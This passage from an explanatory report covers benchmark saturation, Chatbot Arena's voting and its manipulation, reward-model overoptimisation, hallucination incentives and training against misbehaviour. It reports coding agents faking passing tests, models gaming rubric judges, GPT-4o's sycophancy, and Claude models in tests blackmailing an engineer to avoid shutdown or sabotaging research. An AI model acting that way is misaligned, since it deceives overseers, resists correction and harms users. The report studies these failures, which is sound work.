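which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They counted a benchmark as saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were.

Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. If contamination were the main cause of saturation, the private ones should have been less saturated. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so one more or one fewer saturated benchmark among them would change the private rate by 25 percentage points. The result is some evidence that secrecy doesn't reliably prevent saturation, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference.

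The figure of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues did not want very large tests to dominate, so they calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The test counts as saturated if the formula uses √500, or about 22, questions (R = 0.49, S = 0.78), but not if it uses all 500 (R = 2.3, S = 0.004). The order of the benchmarks by saturation hardly changed between the two methods (a rank correlation of 0.92), and that order matters more than the figure of 29 for comparing private tests with public ones.

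Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was weak. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to any fixed test, even if no question ever leaks. Training on similar tasks and ordinary progress would both have this effect. SWE-bench scores seem most likely to reflect a combination of real ability and memorised or copied answers. Mythos Preview kept its lead after the removal of suspicious problems, which points to a real gain in ability, but some passes on flawed tasks are hard to explain without memorisation or copying.

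### Repairing the test

Dan and colleagues describe a thorough repair of SWE-bench Pro. AI agents flagged 200 tasks by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and examining failed attempts by strong models. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. If the tests required something that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions rather than rewriting the tests, which would have changed what the benchmark measured. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to pass the tests using only the new instructions.

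Dan and colleagues also changed where they grade an agent's work. Previously, they graded it in the same workspace the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without fixing anything. They now copy the agent's changes into a fresh workspace before grading them. This caught several cases in which a model that could not download a software component had made a fake one.

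After the repair, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, partly because the tests no longer rejected correct work. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system tested on the old version, and all the leading systems could now solve 15 of those. The test is fairer, but it can no longer rank the best models. It is still useful for comparing costs and for testing cheaper models, which scored as low as 87.2%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the repair doesn't remove solutions that models memorised in training.

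Repairing a benchmark once may not be enough. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that some flaws in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, appeared only when agents became good enough to reach them or to discover shortcuts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues that agent benchmarks need continuous maintenance for this reason, and because the websites and software packages that tasks rely on keep changing. Each new version makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. The difference between 80.3% on the old SWE-bench Pro and 99.4% on the new one, for example, can't be read as 19 points of progress.

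Ganhotra proposes a rule that would help with this, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how reviewers checked the tasks, what unstated details the tests require, what precautions were taken against leaks, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. For Verified, the second score could cover the 418 problems outside OpenAI's list of flawed ones. A model with 93.9% overall and 99% on those problems would look quite different from one with 93.9% on both. But outsiders can't calculate this score until OpenAI releases the list.

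Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a private coding test without describing how it had built or checked the tasks. Secrecy protects such a test from contamination, but it prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks like the `get_annotation` one. Companies could let independent engineers inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many they found to be broken.

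## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by human votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer. It was launched in 2023 by a project that began at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. The person who asks the question also judges the answers, so Arena has no answer key, whereas a coding benchmark needs tests that can recognise a correct solution. Visitors had cast 82 million votes by June 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

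### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any request and sees two answers side by side, then picks the better one, declares a tie or votes "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then among votes that pick a winner,

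P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of these votes, and a 200-point lead means winning 76%. Only differences matter, so a rating of 1,500 has no meaning by itself. Arena finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, which lets it compare models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C. This assumes that a single ranking holds for all requests. If A is better at programming and C at Russian poetry, the result depends on what visitors ask for.

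The top models now have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead means winning 51% of decided votes. Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488, should win 44% of decided votes against Carbon. A buyer who cares about price or speed could reasonably ignore that 21-place difference.

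### Why ask the public?

People use language models for letters, recipes, arguments and vague questions that have no single right answer, and benchmarks with answer keys leave out most of these uses. Visitors to Arena bring their own requests, so its operators don't have to decide what language models are for. New questions arrive every day, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. A model that solves 99% of a coding test can hardly improve its score, but Arena has no maximum score, so a better model can always win more votes.

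Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the site's first 240,000 votes in its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*. They found that visitors' questions were varied enough to separate good models from bad ones, and that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. That agreement is some evidence of convergent validity. But both groups may have favoured clear, well-organised answers, so it doesn't prove that either was judging correctness.

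### What people vote for

A vote could reflect how useful an answer was, whether it was correct, how it was written, or whether it agreed with the voter. Which of these matters most probably depends on the request. People can judge a cover letter they asked for quite well, but may have no idea which of two medical explanations is wrong. GDPval's graders, by contrast, were professionals in the field. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately improved the ratings when language models were the judges, but did not significantly improve crowdsourced ratings. This suggests that people were missing the errors, not just giving them too little weight.

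The length of an answer has a large effect on votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking in which people vote during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its competitor won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users even preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Claude models that reasoned at length before answering did better on hard requests, but these were too rare to improve the models' overall rank. So even honest votes on typical conversations may be a poor measure of a model's ability to solve difficult problems.

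The site's operators tried to separate style from the rest in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). (LMSYS was the research group that ran the site.) Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_A − β_B + γ × (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B).

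Here p is the probability that A wins, β is a model's strength, L is the length of its answer, and γ is the effect of length, which the operators estimate from all the votes. The formula divides the difference in length by the total length, so a gap of 20 tokens has little effect between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a large one between answers of 20 and 40. In a hypothetical example, A's answers are 600 tokens long, B's are 400, and A wins 60% of the votes, which is a lead of 70 points. If γ is 1, length accounts for about half of that lead, leaving an adjusted lead of 36 points.

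The real adjustment also covers headings, bold text and lists, though length has the largest effect. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Visitors now see the adjusted ranking first, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better, but the formula treats the explanation the same way as padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and want to run randomised trials. For example, showing people the same answer with and without headings would isolate the effect of the headings.

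Tone matters too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well moved Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental down and Claude 3.7 up.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in April 2025. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a different model from the one people could download, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

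After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

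Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave much the same explanation on a podcast a few weeks later. Willison quotes him as saying that the released version had "no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The 1,417 may also have fairly reflected how much voters liked the model Meta submitted, but Meta used the score to advertise a different model. The gap between the two models is also a reason for caution about what the score measures, because it appeared when Meta tuned one version for votes but not the other.

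### Picking the best of several

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on the site before the Llama 4 release. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. After noticing anonymous models on the site, they collected random battles from January to March 2025 to identify the developers. They found 10 models from Google and none from academic laboratories.

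A developer saw the scores of all its private models, but the site published a score only for a model that the developer released. If the developer releases the model with the highest score, the published score will tend to be too high, even if the models are equally good. Each measured score is the true rating plus a random error, and the model with the highest score probably had a positive error. With ten equally good models and a standard error of 10 points, the best score is on average about 1.54 standard errors, or 15 points, above the true rating.

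| Equally good variants tested | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model, roughly what 1,200 decided votes against evenly matched opponents would give.

If the variants really differ, part of the top scorer's lead is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top scorer of ten will then land about 34 points above the group's average, with 27 or 28 of those points due to better answers and the rest to luck. Private testing therefore gives a developer a flattering score, but it also helps the developer find the model that Arena's voters like best.

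To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

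The operators had a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text they report about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen both the spread of the simulated scores and the resulting gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is lower than the 22 points in the table mainly because more votes reduce the standard error.

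The bias also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's first 1,200 votes overstate its rating by 15 points, another 1,200 will roughly halve the error. But by then the developer may already have announced the first score.

### Training on the voters' questions

Private tests also give developers data. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every request the site sends to that model, so testing more variants brings it more requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

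LMArena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Adding the two groups in Singh and colleagues' estimate gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data could raise scores. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then ran each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

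| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues call this a relative gain of 112% and conclude that Arena data mostly helps on Arena. LMArena objects that no human voted in the experiment. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the site's rankings, but that correlation comes from models in general and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model could become much more helpful with open-ended questions without knowing more facts.

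The experiment shows that fresh questions give only partial protection. Of the requests in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Most of the rest were new, but practice on similar questions can raise a score too.

### What the operators changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also pointed to a March 2024 policy in which LMSYS (2024) announced "preview testing" of developers' latest models. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that everyone could test several variants. This suggests that the old version had not made this clear, so some developers, such as university laboratories, may not have known they could.

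Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the later policy, which adopts some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Not adopted. Results go to the developer, who can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, if the site has room |
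| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show people the models whose ratings are least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

The operators also added a warning label, which they first planned to use only if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they have marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. To get a score listed before a model's general release, a developer must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. This rule directly addresses what happened with Maverick, while the label helps with lucky scores only if readers notice it.

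Arena now earns money by selling evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to the companies it ranks. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use these evaluations to refine their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office.

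None of this proves that customers get better ratings. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, but not the private tests, where a customer would have the most to gain. Developers still use these tests before major releases. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 under the name "summit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Better, or good enough?

A rating records which answer people preferred, but people may prefer one answer even when they consider both bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed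 no trend in 2024.

The most likely explanation for the rise is that people had become used to better models and expected more. Harder questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rise also appeared among easy English requests and after adjustments for topic and difficulty. It appeared among individual voters too, though Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share.

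The ranking can therefore be stable while satisfaction changes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often as before, with "both are bad" making up 19.4% of votes across the whole site at the start and 20.6% at the end. Both results can be true, and a company that wants to know whether its customers will be happy needs to look at rejection rates as well as ratings.

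Newer sites ask for votes on more specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses and record reasons for their choices. It also describes two predecessors: Copilot Arena, for code suggestions inside a programmer's editor, and SciArena, for answers based on scientific papers. A programmer can judge two suggestions for their own code better than a visitor can judge answers about an unfamiliar subject.

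Arena now also uses evidence other than votes. Its ranking of AI agents, which began in June 2026, draws on what users do, such as downloading the files an agent made, asking it to try again, or correcting it. Arena has had to fix these measures too. Until September, the score for responding to corrections counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent had more chances to score if it made more mistakes and earned no credit for getting everything right the first time.

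## How scores used in training shape a model's behaviour

A benchmark score changes a model only if a developer reacts to it, but a score used in training can change the model directly. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of these steps, the model changes in whatever ways raise the score, including ways the developer did not foresee. In the multitask model of pay, a teacher may teach some reasoning for its own sake, but this kind of training does not reward anything the score leaves out.

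### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four concern a proxy, the quantity someone measures, and a goal, the thing they want.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy is partly noise, so the highest scorers tend to have been lucky. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high scorer's lead that is real is

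variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise).

In the earlier example of a developer testing ten variants on Chatbot Arena, the standard deviation was 20 points for the true ratings and 10 points for the errors, so 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%, of the winner's lead was real. If such errors were the only problem, picking higher scorers would always be worthwhile, but the gain would be smaller than the scores suggest.

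In extremal failure, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Suppose an automatic grader was trained only on answers of up to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. A model trained to maximise the grader's scores may start writing 2,000-word answers that are mostly padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

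Causal failure occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Good legal answers often cite cases because their writers have done the research, but a model can add citations without doing that research. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and its answers came to include more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

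*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial kind as someone trying to game the proxy. An AI example would be a coding agent that replaced the Python program with a script printing "PASSED", which the old SWE-bench Pro allowed.

Too much optimisation for a proxy can be merely useless, or it can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. As an invented example, suppose a grader measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it a huge bonus. A program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest grade. With 10 answers, the phrase rarely appears, and the winner is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer. With 200 answers, the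 average rises to about 2.3. With 10,000, about ten answers will contain the phrase and the best of them will almost certainly win, so the average falls back to about 1.5, the same as with 10 answers.

### A learned stand-in for human judgement

Training a model on people's opinions of its answers takes far more opinions than people can give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those opinions. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. The reward model learns from these choices to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. It can then score millions of new answers that nobody has read.

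Developers commonly use these rewards in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters so that it produces high-reward answers in the first place.

The reward model is a proxy for what people would have chosen. Its score for any answer can be wrong, and both methods favour answers whose scores are too high.

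### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage done by optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

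To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from those of the starting model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then average over the answers the optimised system gives. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

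- best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first formula, R peaks at d = α / 2β. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for every unit of distance. (These numbers are invented, and scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.)

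| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

True quality peaks when the program chooses from about 148 answers. With more answers to choose from, the proxy score keeps rising but the chosen answers get worse, and at a distance of 4 from the starting model they are no better than that model's own. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at the peak.

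For reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, it reaches a score of 1.8 at a distance of about 4.5, then falls back to zero at about 12.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α, 0.2 in the table, to regressional failure. They think β mostly reflects extremal failure, because the proxy is scoring answers unlike any it was trained on. They did not expect adversarial failure from models as weak as theirs, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable of it.

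The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A common precaution, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. Another precaution is to collect new judgements and retrain the proxy as the model changes. They calculated that doing this in k equal stages should add β × d × ln k to the true score, but they did not test it.

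The main limitation is that a model produced the gold scores. Even a model that copies human choices perfectly can mislead, because people sometimes choose what only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

### Retesting the curve

That experiment used models from the GPT-3 family. Since then, some developers have begun training directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge the answers, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

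Developers also use rubrics to score answers to open-ended questions. A language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, such as "mentions the drug's side effects" or "well organised", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on questions from a different source, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers.

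Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more, from 67.5% to about 46%.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap between the two scores isn't very reliable. But if that judge were always too strict by the same amount, this would not explain why its score rose and then fell. The answers also got worse. Late in training they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

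This is a clear case of a model earning credit on a test without doing the task. In the later part of the medical run, the training judge passed about 40% of all the criteria that the stronger judge marked as unmet. These made up more than half of the criteria the training judge passed.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one of them isn't always rewarded. When about half the criteria were ignored, the largest model's score on the science questions averaged 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% without the remedy. True quality still fell from its peak, but by less. Each figure comes from a single training run.

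The rise and fall therefore also occurs with a newer kind of reward, but not with every proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. In their model, the improvement in true quality can be at most

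σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

M is the number of comparisons people have made, K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. Suppose p is 1%. With 1,000 comparisons and unlimited optimisation, the ceiling is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 comparisons it is 3.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by less than 60%. In the second case, the ceiling stops rising once K reaches about 7.6, and further optimisation only gives the model more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

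To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The best true quality they could reach grew with the number of comparisons (M) roughly as predicted. But for their smallest proxy, the predicted curve (the square root of ln M) and plain ln M fit the data almost equally well. They also only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model on the rewards.

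### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A score can also teach a bad habit even when every answer is graded correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of someone's birthday gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives a better average score, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer scored −3 points, the same guess would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points on average, and the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

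Models begin to give false answers before scores influence their training. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text will make up some answers even if the text contains no errors, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but declining would lower its accuracy scores.

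OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows apply different penalties to the same results:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
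| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, reports a test of one way to reduce errors. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would reject it.

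### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and the penalty that goes with it. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model that is right with probability p should answer when p − (1 − p) × L is above zero, which means when p is above L / (1 + L). To set a threshold of t, the penalty should therefore be t / (1 − t):

| Answer only if more than | Cost of a wrong answer |
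|---|---|
| 0% sure | 0 |
| 50% sure | 1 |
| 75% sure | 3 |
| 90% sure | 9 |

(The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty is right for every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little damage, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. If the question states the penalty, a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. Stating the penalty also makes comparisons between models fairer. Neither model in the SimpleQA table was told of any penalty, and if one had applied, a model that declined every question would have beaten both. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini once the question states the scoring, since it can then guess when told to.

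They acknowledge several weaknesses. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because errors differ in seriousness and a biography may contain one false statement or ten. The rule also gives no particular credit for hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant, all of which a good assistant can do. The choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary too.

The proposal may also teach caution that doesn't carry over to ordinary use. A question that lists penalties is obviously a test question, and a model could learn to be careful only when it sees one, but users rarely state a threshold. A model can also learn to decline too often. The full title of *Better Call Reward* describes its legal model's behaviour as "strategic abstention".

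Few benchmarks give credit for "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones, including SWE-bench and the science quiz GPQA. Nine gave none, and the tenth, WildBench, might give some. In the *Nature* version of their paper, from April 2026, they still found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong. Artificial Analysis does give credit for not making answers up in AA-Omniscience, but that credit accounts for only 5% of its Intelligence Index.

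### The update that flattered users

Accuracy scores mostly affect models through developers' choices, but developers also use feedback in training, and OpenAI had a problem with such feedback in 2025. On 25 April, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and endorsed harmful ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

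OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to answers, according to its announcement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The company said it had updated GPT‑4o to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective", but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer. If a model praises a user's poor business plan, the user may well give it a thumbs-up, and the training data won't include the money they lose a year later. Friendliness probably improves answers up to a point, so this looks like a mixture of causal and extremal failure. But OpenAI didn't say in its account how much of the change came from the ratings rather than from other parts of the update.

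OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with the business plan, but it is still a proxy, since some people could be happy for years with an assistant that always agrees with them. The company also changed how it decides on releases. In a follow-up that Willison quotes, it said that problems with a model's personality should be enough to stop a launch. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

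### Training on the test or on the reasons

A developer who finds bad behaviour can build a test for it and then train the model until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works at Anthropic. The tests put a model in charge of a fictional task and gave it an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, so it could try blackmail. The others offered chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

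The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well. They then tried answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they used a different kind of data, ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Data size is in tokens:

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
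| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Judged only by these tests, the last two rows are equally good, apart from the cost of the data. The researchers also ran an automated audit for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on situations like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category. Anthropic had used test-like situations to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike the training data it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

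In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this is like coaching that raises a pupil's test scores without changing their schoolwork. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the developer also loses a way to detect the problem. After such training, a low rate of blackmail on the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

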